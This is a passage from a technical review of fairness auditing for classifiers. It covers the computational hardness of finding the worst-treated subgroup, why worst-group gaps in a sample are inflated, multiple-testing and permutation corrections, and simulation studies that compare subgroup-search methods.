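Kearns and colleagues' result allows for difficult data, and real data may be easier. Learning theorists have fast algorithms for Gaussian data, where every attribute follows a bell curve. But these algorithms don't fit the original equivalence. Boosting, the usual way to strengthen a weak learner, gives some examples more weight than others, so the reweighted data no longer follow a bell curve.

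Hsu and colleagues' fixed-size version needs no reweighting. The auditor solves one learning problem for each group size tried and keeps the worst group. Trying sizes from 10% to 90% of the population in steps of one percentage point lowers the gap found by at most 0.02.

This gave them the first approximation method with a guarantee for a large class of groups, the homogeneous halfspaces. These are linear subgroups with a threshold of zero, so on Gaussian data centred at zero, each contains exactly half the population. The soft-membership formula that Bajaj and colleagues print has no intercept, so its groups have the same form. For any fixed tolerance ε, the method runs in polynomial time and finds a group whose acceptance rate differs from the overall rate by within 2ε of the largest such difference.

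The guarantee requires too many records to be practical. The number needed is the number of attributes raised to a power that grows as ε shrinks. Even if that power were only 1/ε, an audit of 20 attributes with ε = 0.1 would need 20^10 records, about ten trillion. The guarantee also covers only groups that contain half the population, so it excludes minorities. And it assumes that attributes follow a bell curve, but protected attributes such as race and sex don't. Hsu and colleagues note that an auditor can test whether data have the properties such algorithms need, but categorical data would be unlikely to pass.

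A proof for linear subgroups of any size shows that, even on Gaussian data, no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee finding a group whose gap is any useful fraction of the largest. Nor can such an auditor reliably tell whether a disadvantaged group exists.

The proof relies on a problem from cryptography called Learning With Errors (LWE). Given many points, each with a number attached, the task is to tell whether the numbers are random or come from a secret weighted sum of each point's coordinates, wrapped around like the hours on a clock, with a little noise added. The proof turns this into an audit by treating each point as a person and having the model accept people whose number falls in the lower half of the clock. If the numbers are random, the model accepts people at random and every linear subgroup has a gap of zero. If they come from the secret sum, the model accepts and refuses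 people in thin alternating stripes, and some linear subgroup has a gap. An auditor who could distinguish the two cases would therefore have solved LWE.

Hsu and colleagues found the gap by comparing two parallel boundaries on either side of part of an accepted stripe. At least one boundary had to miss the centre of the data, so their proof didn't apply to homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundaries pass through the centre. Huang and Juba (2026) covered this case in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*. They split the population at the centre, with a boundary perpendicular to the secret direction. On one side, each accepted stripe is slightly nearer the centre than the refused stripe that follows it, so it contains slightly more people. These differences add up to a gap of about 0.05 times the combined width of two neighbouring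 stripes. If each stripe is 0.05 standard deviations wide, the gap is about 0.005.

They conclude that, with d attributes and any positive c, no polynomial-time method can always come within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the largest gap. No such method can guarantee even a 1/d fraction of the largest gap, or 1/d², or any other fixed power of 1/d. Using the discrimination score instead doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the score equals four times the size-weighted gap when a group contains half the population.

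The new bound doesn't contradict the 2024 method, whose tolerance stays fixed. As attributes are added, the gaps in the hard cases shrink and eventually fall below any fixed tolerance. The bound is also asymptotic, so it has little bearing on an audit of ordinary size. With d = 100 attributes, 1/√(log d) is about 0.47, while no size-weighted gap can exceed 0.25.

### Combinations of yes-or-no attributes

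Davidson and Ravi study a question closer to an ordinary audit. Given two classes of people, such as accepted and refused applicants, they ask whether there is a set of attributes such that at most α people in one class, and at least β in the other, have at least one of those attributes. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, by reduction from Set Cover, a classic NP-complete problem. A proposed answer is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one would give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are easy to check.

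Davidson and Ravi's later *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs* (2025) presents the theorem for "or" rules only and leaves conjunctions as a conjecture. With two classes, however, conjunctions follow from the same proof if every attribute is replaced by its opposite. Suppose a town can build ten fire stations on any of 100 sites and wants to serve every neighbourhood. This is a Set Cover problem, and it can be rewritten as an audit:

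- Create one attribute for each site.
- Create an accepted person for each neighbourhood, with the attributes of all the sites that do *not* serve it.
- Create a refused person for each site, with every attribute except that site's own.

Any choice of sites gives a conjunction that requires the attributes of those sites. The conjunction excludes an accepted person whenever one of the chosen sites serves the neighbourhood that person represents, and it excludes one refused person for each chosen site. So a conjunction that contains no accepted people and at least 90 refused people exists exactly when stations at ten sites can serve the whole town. A fast search for such conjunctions would therefore solve Set Cover quickly.

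Davidson and Ravi also argue that the difficulty makes their test hard to sidestep, since a company couldn't efficiently adjust an unfair result until it passed, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. A model that accepts everybody has no gap in any group, and a company can build it without searching for groups. Repairing a model while changing only a few decisions may well be hard, but that needs a separate proof.

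### Whether the assumptions still hold

These results are all conditional on assumptions that certain problems are hard, and an assumption of this kind was refuted in 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with three variables per condition, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. OpenAI had published its own refutation, and Aaronson (2026) estimates in *Podcast about the Topic* that its algorithm runs in roughly exp(n/√log n) time.

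None of the theorems above uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Stronger claims that relied on it, such as that a search over d attributes must take at least 2^(cd) steps for some constant c, are no longer supported. The saving is modest because √log n is less than 4 for a million variables, so the running time is still enormous and far from polynomial. P versus NP remains open, so the results of Kearns and colleagues and of Davidson and Ravi still stand.

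The Gaussian results need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that no algorithm can solve LWE with d coordinates in time 2^(d^c) for any fixed c below 1. Huang and Juba defend this assumption by pointing out that a fast LWE algorithm would also solve a well-studied problem about short vectors in lattices, for which the best known algorithms take exponential time.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has already led to attempts to break LWE. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, uses the new techniques to attack versions of LWE with extra structure. The exponent in the attack's running time is again roughly n/√log n, which is bigger than n^0.99 for large n, so even a fully proved attack of this kind wouldn't break the assumption. The main derivation also needs much less noise than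 the auditing proofs use, and the paper does not claim a practical attack. The assumption therefore still stands, but researchers have had less time to test it against the new methods than against the old ones.

### What this means for a real audit

No fast method can guarantee to find the worst group in every dataset unless one of these assumptions is false. If a company sells a quick auditing tool with such a guarantee for all conjunctions or linear subgroups, either the guarantee is wrong or the tool disproves one of the assumptions, which would be a major discovery.

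The search in a particular audit may still be easy, because an audit involves one dataset and the proofs describe what happens as the number of attributes grows without limit. An auditor with twelve categorical attributes and a sensible minimum group size can list all the groups. The hard cases are also unusual. A bank's model is unlikely to accept people in hundreds of thin stripes along a secret direction unless someone designed it to hide a disparity, and in that case the hidden gap for any linear subgroup would be small.

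The equivalence also gives reason for optimism. Logistic regression, boosting and neural networks regularly succeed at learning problems that are intractable in the worst case, as Kearns and colleagues point out. Because the equivalence holds for each data distribution separately, a learner that predicts a model's decisions well on one dataset also finds a disadvantaged group in that dataset. The learner still has to return a rule from the chosen group class. If a neural network can predict refusals from race, age and disability, the model treats some combinations differently, but the group the network defines may be neither a conjunction nor a linear subgroup.

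### Finding a group and certifying that there is none

A simple recount can confirm that a group is disadvantaged, however the auditor found it, but no comparably short check can confirm that no such group exists, because that claim is about every group in the class.

A heuristic search that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that the classifier is fair, and local optima are only part of the reason. If the LWE assumption holds, any fast search must behave almost identically on the striped model, which has a disadvantaged linear subgroup, and on the lottery, which has none. If the search would find nothing in either case, that result can't be evidence that there is no such subgroup.

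Running several heuristics gives some reassurance, especially if they recover groups that the auditor has planted in similar data, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the gap.

An exact search that finishes without finding a disadvantaged subgroup proves that the sample contains none of the kind it searched for. Davidson and Ravi rely on this when they call a result fair because their integer program has no solution. Their conclusion holds for the attributes, type of rule and thresholds they chose, provided the solver finished.

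Hsu and colleagues also warn that commercial solvers for integer programs can report that no solution exists when one does. The solvers owe some of their speed to rounded arithmetic and complicated shortcuts for discarding cases, and errors in either can cause this. A recount would expose a wrongly reported group, but not a wrongly discarded one. Researchers are working on solvers that also produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until those are fast enough, an auditor who needs a certificate can use a different program to list all the groups above the minimum size, where the data allow it, and compare the answers.

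## Why the worst group in a sample looks worse than it is

An exact search finds the worst-treated group in a sample, but when the rule defining that group is applied to next year's applicants, the gap will usually be smaller. Part of any gap in a sample comes from the model and part from luck, and a search for the largest gap tends to select groups that had bad luck.

### A thousand groups and a fair coin

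Suppose a classifier ignores its inputs and flips a fair coin for each person, and an auditor checks it on 1,000 separate groups of 50 people. The favourable rate in a group varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. A group chosen in advance would have about a 1 in 770 chance of getting 14 or fewer favourable predictions. But the worst of the 1,000 groups typically gets 13 or 14, about 23 points below average, even though the model treats everybody identically. This subgroup is spurious, and another 50 people of the same kind would get about 25 favourable predictions.

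The exaggeration grows only slowly as more groups are searched, but it shrinks a lot when each group has more people. The worst of a million groups of 50 people would be about 33 points below average, but the worst of 1,000 groups of 5,000 would be only about 2 points below.

Picking the worst-looking group also inflates real gaps. Suppose one of the 1,000 groups has a true favourable rate of 30%. It has the lowest measured rate, without a tie, in only about 31% of samples, because at least one of the other 999 often has an equal or lower measured rate by chance. When it is the lowest, its measured gap averages about 27 points, although the true gap is 20.

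Real subgroups overlap, and the same chance variation affects groups that share members. The worst gap is therefore smaller than it would be among the same number of groups with no overlap. If all 1,000 groups contained the same 40 people and differed only in the other ten, the worst would typically be about 9 points below average instead of 23. Overlap also means that the same few unlucky people can appear in the results under dozens of descriptions, so ten alarming groups may amount to one piece of evidence.

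### How wrong a sample can be

Kearns and colleagues limit this error with a uniform convergence bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the size-weighted gap in a sample of m people is, with high probability, within √(V/m) of the true gap for every group in the class at once. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the rules can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. For linear subgroups, it is the number of attributes plus one. If the auditor allows every possible set of people as a group, V has no limit and the bound is useless.

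The full theorem adds a term for the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, so that it also covers a model trained on the records used for the audit. An auditor who tests a finished model on records that weren't used to train it can drop that term.

Němeček and colleagues give explicit numbers for conjunctions. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

true discrepancy ≤ sample discrepancy + 4·√((2d + ln(2/δ)) / 2N),

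where both discrepancies are the maximum over all conjunctions, d is the number of yes-or-no attributes, and N is the number of accepted people or of refused people, whichever is smaller. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, the added term is about 0.14, and the guarantee holds with 90% probability. With N = 100,000 it is about 0.04.

For a single rule, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that the chance of the group's share of the sample being wrong by more than t is at most 2e^(−2Nt²). There are 3^d conjunctions, so the chance that any of them is wrong by more than t is at most 3^d times that bound. Solving for t shows that the error depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, which is why a huge class of groups needs only a moderate amount of data. The argument applies separately to the accepted people and the refused people, and the two errors add up.

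The published constants are loose. Using Hoeffding's inequality directly, with the exact count of 3^10 rules, reduces the term for N = 10,000 from 0.14 to 0.054. Using the 56 million subgroups of ACS Public Coverage instead would raise it only to 0.066.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the true discrepancy, which an auditor needs to certify a model. The same proof also gives a lower bound, which the auditor finds by subtracting the term from the sample discrepancy of a group the search has found. If the sample discrepancy is 0.10, the tighter term gives a lower bound of 0.046, but the published term is too large to give a positive one.

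### Why size-weighted gaps are easier to estimate

Suppose a sample contains 10,000 people and the model accepts half of them. The typical sampling error in the favourable rate is 5 percentage points for a group of 100 and 1 point for a group of 2,500. Multiplying these errors by the groups' shares of the sample, 1% and 25%, gives errors in the size-weighted gap of 0.0005 and 0.0025. After weighting, the small group has the smaller error, so a single margin can cover every group.

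But weighting adds no information about the small group, and dividing by the group's share to recover the raw gap brings back the error of 5 points. The same problem affects the tighter margin of 0.054 for the discrepancy. When the model accepts half of all applicants, that margin corresponds to one of 0.0135 for the size-weighted gap. Dividing by p(1 − p) gives the margin for the discrimination score, which is 0.05 for a group with half the population and 0.08 for one with a fifth. For a group with 1% of the population it is 1.4, which is more than the highest possible score.

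Cherian and Candès (2023) explain in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that some groups in a large collection are always tiny, so the raw gaps don't all converge to their true values as the sample grows. Standard methods for measuring uncertainty then fail.

### Summary measures are too high as well

Many fairness tools report a single number for all groups, such as the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such measures and found that all of them overestimate the true disparity on average. For the variance of the groups' rates, they derive the exact excess:

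expected variance in the sample = true variance + average sampling variance.

If a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people, the true variance in accuracy between groups is zero. The sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, so the measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. An attribute with many small categories will also look more unfair than one with a few large categories. A company comparing 40 languages with 15 age bands could conclude that its model has a language problem even if the true differences between languages are the same size as those between age bands.

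Subtracting the estimated sampling variance corrects the measure on average, but putting an interval around the corrected value is harder. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the original sample with replacement and recalculates the measure, which adds sampling noise a second time. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with equally accurate groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after one subtraction of the sampling variance. Subtracting it roughly twice raised the coverage to more than 99%. In the Adult census data, their uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates between races and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

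This correction helps an auditor judge whether the groups differ at all. It doesn't identify the worst group or correct that group's gap.

### Restricting the search

The simplest remedy is a minimum group size, fixed before the search. It limits the noise in each group, but it doesn't control the rate of false alarms. The coin example had a minimum of 50 people and still produced a gap of 23 points. A minimum also excludes small minorities from the audit.

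*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed minimum with a test that depends on the group's size. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable predictions, the test uses the standard normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval. This version of the test starts from a flat prior over four shares (favourable and unfavourable, inside and outside the group), updates it with the data, simulates plausible values of the gap, and reports a violation if the central 95% of those values excludes zero. Each test concerns a single group, so an auditor who tests many groups still has to correct for the number of tests.

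The complexity penalty in Bias Scan and Conditional Bias Scan makes the search prefer short rules. In their COMPAS analysis, Boxer and colleagues subtracted 1 from the score for each attribute value that a rule listed, unless the rule allowed all of that attribute's values. Since the score is a logarithm, adding a value to a rule was worthwhile only if it made the data about 2.7 times more likely. The penalty reduces overfitting for attributes with many values, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. It also makes the search less likely to pick out a disadvantaged group that takes a long rule to describe.

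### Checking the group on other people

With sample splitting, the auditor searches one part of the records, writes down the rule for the worst group, and then measures that group's gap in the held-out records. Luck in the first part has no effect on the second, so the new estimate is unbiased and an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid, however many groups the search considered. The method works for any search, including a gradient search that stopped at a local optimum.

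The guarantee fails if the auditor has already used the held-out data for anything else. Holstege and colleagues point out that settings, such as the number of clusters, must be chosen without using that data. Reporting the most striking of several random splits also brings back the selection bias. In the Dutch student-grant audit, the largest difference between clusters persisted in the held-out data.

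Splitting the data leaves less for both the search and the check. In the example with one truly disadvantaged group, halving every group of 50 leaves 25 people per group for the search. The disadvantaged group then comes last on its own only about 8% of the time and ties for last another 9%. The auditor would usually test a spurious subgroup on the held-out data, correctly find no gap there, and miss the disadvantaged group. Testing several candidates helps, but the tests then need a correction for multiple comparisons.

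A gap can also be real in new data even though the model learned it from noise. Holstege and colleagues simulated outcomes unrelated to people's attributes and trained a logistic regression on them. The regression still gave different clusters different predictions, and an ordinary test on held-out data correctly detected the differences. They suggest shuffling the true outcomes to check whether such differences exceed what a model would learn from noise. I would put less weight on the shuffling test when auditing a system in use, because the people it refuses are refused whether or not the model learned the difference from noise.

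### Correcting for the number of groups

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of groups. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 1,000 groups, the auditor tests each one at the 0.005% level. This works however much the groups overlap, and it takes no extra computing.

In the coin example, a group of 50 named in advance would need 18 or fewer favourable predictions to be significant at the 5% level. The correction lowers that limit to 11, which reduces the chance of detecting the group with a true rate of 30% from 86% to 14%. The auditor must also count every group the search could have returned, not just those it examined. There are infinitely many linear subgroups with continuous weights, so simple counting doesn't work for them.

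A less strict alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. Cherian and Candès use it for flagging because they consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate of fairness. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For 1,000 groups and a rate of 10%, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.1/1,000, and flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. If 50 groups have p-values below 0.005, it flags them all, whereas Bonferroni at the same 10% would require p-values below 0.0001. Cherian and Candès prove that the procedure controls the false discovery rate in large samples for yes-or-no outcomes, even when groups overlap, provided that the benchmark rate is known and no group is vanishingly small. The guarantee covers the list as a whole, so any particular group on it may be a false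 alarm.

### Repeating the whole search on shuffled data

SySurv and Conditional Bias Scan both use a permutation test, which measures how high a score the search reaches when there is nothing to find. To test for unequal approval rates, the auditor can:

1. Run the search and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the model's predictions among the people, which breaks any link with their attributes but keeps the overall approval rate.
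3. Run exactly the same search again, with the same limits and restarts, and record its highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 999 times.
5. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

A permutation test keeps the chance of a false alarm at the chosen level and automatically accounts for overlap between groups. For the 1,000 groups that share 40 of their 50 members, a group would need about 14 or fewer favourable predictions to be significant, compared with 11 or fewer under Bonferroni. For groups that don't overlap, the two thresholds are almost the same. Boxer and colleagues chose permutation for their scan because they expected Bonferroni to miss far more real bias. Permutation requires running the search hundreds of times, and their scan needs a separate set of runs for each protected class.

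A small p-value shows that the model's predictions are related to the attributes somehow, but not that every part of the rule matters. Suppose a model accepts 60% of men and 40% of women and ignores everything else. The search might return "women over 60 born abroad", and the test would be highly significant because of the difference between men and women, even though age and birthplace are in the rule by chance. Shuffling predictions separately among men and among women would reveal this. The test also doesn't estimate the true gap, so the inflated figure from the sample still needs correcting.

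The cut-off test that Debelak uses in FairTree needs no shuffling, but it corrects for the number of attributes at each branching point separately, so a tree with many branches has several chances of a false split.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès calculate a margin of error for each group such that all the margins hold together:

1. For every group, calculate the difference between its average outcome and the overall average.
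2. Draw a bootstrap sample and record how much each group's difference changes.
3. Divide each change by a scale that depends on the group's size, and keep the largest result.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of these largest results stay below.
5. Multiply that value by each group's scale to get its margin.

As the sample grows, the chance that every bound is correct approaches 95%. This holds for any group class with a finite VC dimension, including linear subgroups. The auditor can therefore look at the results, choose the most alarming group, and still rely on its bound. Unlike a permutation test, the method shows how large the gap is likely to be. If the worst group is 23 points below average and its margin is 15, the auditor can report a true gap of at least 8 points.

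The guarantee is approximate in small samples. In one simulation with 200 records, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 81%. Small groups also get very wide margins. Under the recommended settings, the margin shrinks with the square root of group size for groups that make up at least 1% of the sample. Below 1%, it widens much faster as groups get smaller, so a group with 0.25% of the sample has a margin 16 times as wide as one with 1%.

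Step 3 requires finding the largest change over the whole class of groups in every bootstrap sample, so the search is repeated hundreds of times. Cherian and Candès also offer a version that only decides whether a group passes a fixed tolerance. This version uses a size-weighted sum, which makes the search much faster for some infinite classes, such as intervals, but it is less sensitive for small groups.

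### Whether a simple boundary rules out chance

Bajaj and colleagues present their search as a kind of hypothesis test. They assume the model is fair and look for the most extreme evidence against that assumption. They also argue that a simple boundary between the group they find and everyone else makes it less likely that the group arose by chance.

This is correct when "simple" means that the search had few rules to choose from. Ten yes-or-no attributes allow only 20 rules that require a single value, but 59,048 conjunctions in total, so a search limited to the 20 has far fewer chances to pick a group that looks worse than it is by luck.

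However, a boundary can be simple to describe and still come from a very large class. If 1,000 people are plotted by two continuous attributes, a straight line can divide them in about a million ways. More attributes make chance gaps larger. Suppose the model is a lottery that accepts half of 1,000 people, and each person has 94 unrelated attributes that follow bell curves. A linear rule fitted by least squares will typically split them into halves with a discrimination score of about 0.24. This gap is pure chance, even though the boundary is linear and the group is large. Limiting the rule to a few key attributes reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because the search still chooses which attributes to keep.

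To get a p-value, which simplicity alone doesn't provide, the auditor needs to know how high the best score would be if the model were fair. A permutation test can estimate this. Alternatively, the auditor could divide the allowed chance of a false alarm, say 5%, before the search, with half for the 20 single-value rules and half for the 59,028 longer ones. The auditor then tests each single-value rule at the 0.125% level and each longer rule at about the 0.00004% level. This makes it easier for simple rules to reach significance while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

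### When a correction hides real harm

All these corrections make a real gap harder to detect, especially in small groups. According to Ferrara and colleagues, when a model refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before any test at the 5% level can show a disadvantage. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 groups, the minimum rises to about 100.

Larger datasets help, but detecting a gap in a rare group takes many records. When about half of all predictions are favourable, an auditor needs about 200 members of a group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points. If the group is 1% of the population, the dataset needs about 20,000 records. Correcting for testing 1,000 groups triples both numbers. In Debelak's simulations with 500 people, the better version of FairTree detected a fixed disadvantage 91% of the time when it affected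 100 people, but only 32% of the time when it affected 50.

Groups defined by several attributes are the most likely to be too small to test adequately. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares two clinical prediction models, reports that 75% of the groups defined by one attribute were large enough for an adequate test, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. In *KAISEN* (2026), another audit of clinical models, combinations such as race and type of insurance had the largest gaps, but their smallest groups had only 30 to 45 patients, and the planned significance tests covered only single attributes.

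A non-significant result for such a group is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling these groups unresolved and reporting the raw gap, its confidence interval, the number of people in the group, and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data or pool similar groups, although pooling may hide the combination of attributes that prompted the audit. If the group is still too small and the auditor has reason to suspect harm, the paper suggests examining the decision procedure, including the features it uses, how they relate to the protected attribute, and documented practice.

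## Simulations in which the disadvantaged group is known

When an audit of real data finds no disadvantaged group, either the model is fair or the search missed one. The auditor cannot tell which, because nobody knows how the model treats every subgroup in the population. In a simulation, the researcher knows because they chose whether to include a disadvantaged group in the data.

Researchers can measure how often a search misses a disadvantaged group by planting one in simulated data, and how often it raises a false alarm by running it on data without one. They need both rates because a search can avoid every miss by always reporting something, or every false alarm by never reporting anything.

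A search can also detect a disadvantage but return the wrong people, so some studies measure how much the returned group overlaps with the planted one. Jaccard similarity is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of returned people who belong to the planted group and the share of the planted group that the search returns. If the planted group has 600 members and the search returns 400 of them and nobody else, the Jaccard similarity is 0.67 and the F1 score is 0.8.

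### What held-out data and corrections cost

Holstege and colleagues tested the clustering method from their Dutch audit in 1,000 simulations. Each dataset has 1,000 people in five equal clusters, described by two features. Each cluster's centre is a random number between −1 and 1, the same for both features, and its members scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. Each person also has a value on the bias measure, with the same standard deviation. In one scenario, the average bias is zero in every cluster. In the other, it rises in equal steps from −1 in the first cluster to 1 in the fifth.

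When the bias was constant, the clusters the method found still differed substantially on the records used to form them, but the differences disappeared on held-out data. When the bias rose, the held-out data still revealed the increase, though slightly less often.

Because the auditor tests several clusters, using held-out data was not enough to keep false alarms at the intended 5%. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. In the simulations, a Bonferroni correction reduced the rate from far above 5% to no higher than 5%.

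The correction also made real differences harder to detect. Holstege and colleagues plot this loss without giving exact rates, but a standard power calculation shows how large it can be. If a single test on all the records would detect a gap in one cluster 80% of the time, correcting for five clusters lowers that to about 59%. If the auditor also sets aside half the records for the search, it falls to about 28%. The loss is much smaller for gaps as large as the biggest ones in these simulations.

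These results are about the statistical tests more than the clustering. A simulation counts as a detection if any cluster differs significantly from the rest, whether or not it resembles a planted one. The planted clusters also overlap heavily, and because their positions are random, two with opposite biases can lie so close together that no method that clusters people by these features could separate them.

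### A gap learned from noise

Holstege and colleagues also ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a logistic regression learns gaps from noise. Each person had a 50% chance of a positive outcome, whatever their features, yet a t-test on held-out data often found that the model's predictions differed significantly between clusters.

This happens because a regression fitted to noise still gives each feature a small weight. Predictions therefore rise slightly in some direction, and clusters at different points along that direction get different average predictions. Shrinking the weights doesn't help much, because the t-test compares the gap between clusters with the spread of predictions, and the two shrink together.

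When Holstege and colleagues instead used a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles of the outcomes, the differences were no longer frequently significant.

The two tests don't contradict each other. The model treats the clusters differently, but no more than a model trained on coin tosses would. Holstege and colleagues leave the choice of test to the user. The choice matters much less when the bias measure is accuracy, because a model trained on coin tosses is right about half the time in every cluster. Even the ordinary test rarely found a difference with that measure.

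### Bias planted in court records

Boxer and colleagues tested Conditional Bias Scan on 100 partly synthetic datasets. They kept the real attributes of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data, so the attributes were correlated as they are in practice, and generated everything else:

1. Choose a protected class at random, such as women.
2. Choose two other attributes at random, and include each of their values in the planted group's rule with a probability of 50%.
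3. Give each person a true risk of reoffending that depends on their attributes and on a random term, then draw the outcome.
4. Set the predicted risk equal to the true risk plus a little noise.
5. Plant a bias against members of the protected class who fit the rule, by raising their predicted risk or lowering their true risk.

The changes in step 5 are on the log-odds scale. An increase of 1 raises a predicted risk of 50% to 73%, and a risk of 20% to 40%.

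The simulations tested four versions of the scan. Two compare predictions among people with the same outcome, and two compare outcomes among people with the same prediction. Within each pair, one version uses raw probabilities and the other uses yes-or-no labels. All four had a higher Jaccard similarity with the planted group than the two rival methods, GerryFair's auditor and Multiaccuracy Boost, which repeatedly fits a regression to a model's errors and corrects its predictions. Raw probabilities generally gave better results than labels, which discard information.

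The scan's advantage was largest for small groups. When the bias affected the entire protected class, Multiaccuracy Boost was about as accurate as the scan, and so was GerryFair if the bias was in the predictions.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the rival methods were built mainly to repair models, and Boxer and colleagues had to adapt both to search in only one direction. GerryFair also compares each group's error rate with the overall rate, while the planted bias is a difference from similar people outside the protected class. In this data, risk varies with the attributes even without bias, so GerryFair may return a group that simply has a high risk. The study measures only overlap, so it doesn't show how often the scan's significance test gives a false positive.

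### When base rates differ

In a second set of simulations, Boxer and colleagues changed the planted group's true and predicted risks by the same amount, so its members reoffended more or less often and the model predicted this correctly. When the risks rose, the two scans that compare people with the same outcome picked out the group. The rival methods and the scan that compares people with the same predicted probability did not.

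A model can predict risk accurately for two groups and still have a higher false positive rate in one of them. Suppose it correctly gives 50 people a 20% risk of reoffending and another 50 a 60% risk, and labels everyone above 50% as high risk. On average, 60 of these 100 people don't reoffend, and 20 of those 60 are labelled high risk, a false positive rate of 33%. In a second group, the model correctly gives 20 people a 20% risk and 80 people a 60% risk. On average, 48 of them don't reoffend, and 32 of those 48 are labelled high risk, so the rate is 67%. Whether it is a false alarm to flag the second group as disadvantaged depends on the fairness measure. It is if the measure is the accuracy of the predicted risks, but not if it is the false positive rate.

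A difference in base rates can also hide a planted bias. Boxer and colleagues lowered a group's true risk by 1 on the log-odds scale without changing its predicted risk, then lowered both by up to 1 more. The model still overestimated the group's risk, but it now gave the group's members lower scores than similar people outside the protected class. The group therefore had no excess of false positives, and the accuracy of the scans that compare people with the same outcome fell to nearly zero. The scan that compares people with the same predicted probability stayed accurate throughout, for both kinds of planted bias.

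### False alarms and misses in FairTree

Debelak provides the most complete count of both kinds of error. His simulations imitate an automated essay grader whose scores scatter around the true ones. Each essay has five yes-or-no attributes, and in some datasets the grader's average error depends on the first attribute, which splits the sample in half. He compared two versions of FairTree, one based on a scaled sum of the errors and one on shuffling, with SliceLine, a tool that looks for combinations of categories with high error. He left out Slice Finder because he found no current software for it.

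With its default threshold, SliceLine never flagged anything. Debelak therefore also ran it with a threshold chosen to make it more sensitive. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 datasets in which each method flagged at least one attribute:

| Essays | Planted difference | FairTree, scaled sum | FairTree, shuffling | SliceLine, sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 2.0% | 4.4% | 94.3% |
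| 100 | 0.2 points | 11.1% | 5.6% | 94.7% |
| 200 | none | 2.7% | 5.4% | 76.0% |
| 200 | 0.2 points | 42.8% | 6.2% | 78.0% |
| 500 | none | 3.1% | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| 500 | 0.2 points | 93.5% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | none | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | 100% | 17.4% | 13.8% |

With 100 essays, SliceLine flags a subgroup about 94% of the time whether or not a difference has been planted, so its flags are not evidence of a real difference. Both versions of FairTree keep the false alarm rate near or below 5%, but only the version that uses the scaled sum detects the planted difference reliably, and it needs about 500 essays.

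Much of this difference probably comes from the data each method receives. The scaled sum uses signed errors, so it can detect that one group's marks are too low. SliceLine and the shuffling version use squared errors, which lose the sign. In this set-up, a shift of 0.2 points raises the average squared error only from about 0.33 to 0.37, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The results don't show that shuffling is a weak test in general. SliceLine also looks for large errors and was not designed to control false alarms.

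Debelak also tried more realistic set-ups, with 200 datasets each. In one, pupils were aged 13 to 18 and the grader penalised those under 15. The scaled sum found the problem in every dataset. SliceLine, which received age in four equal bands, flagged something in only 7% of them. One band, from about 14¼ to 15½, included both penalised pupils and others.

The scaled sum did worse when two attributes were correlated. In these datasets, the grader penalised one essay topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The scaled sum always detected a problem, but it correctly identified the topic in only 66% of datasets. One likely reason is that it uses half the essays to order the three topics and tests only the other half, while it can test sex on all of them. A company that acted on the wrong answer would look for sex discrimination when the grader was penalising a topic.

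In a final check, Debelak planted faults in a real model's predictions on the Adult census data. He added 0.35 to the predictions for people under 25 and random noise to those for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. Both versions of FairTree detected both faults and did not flag a shuffled copy of age, although a single control can't establish a false alarm rate. When he grouped age and hours into bands of ten, FairTree put the age cut-off at 35 rather than 25, and SliceLine missed both faults and returned the subgroup of men instead.

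### Gradient searches

Xu and Vreeken tested DiffSub, their gradient-based search for differences between two populations, on simulated data with 2,000 people. Two randomly chosen features define the planted group, which contains 30% of the people. Belonging to one population instead of the other changes the outcome by 1 outside the group and by between 1.5 and 4 inside it. DiffSub had higher F1 scores than the competing methods in all three set-ups, and it improved as the planted effect grew. It also stayed accurate when they added irrelevant features, which is encouraging for gradient searches with many attributes.

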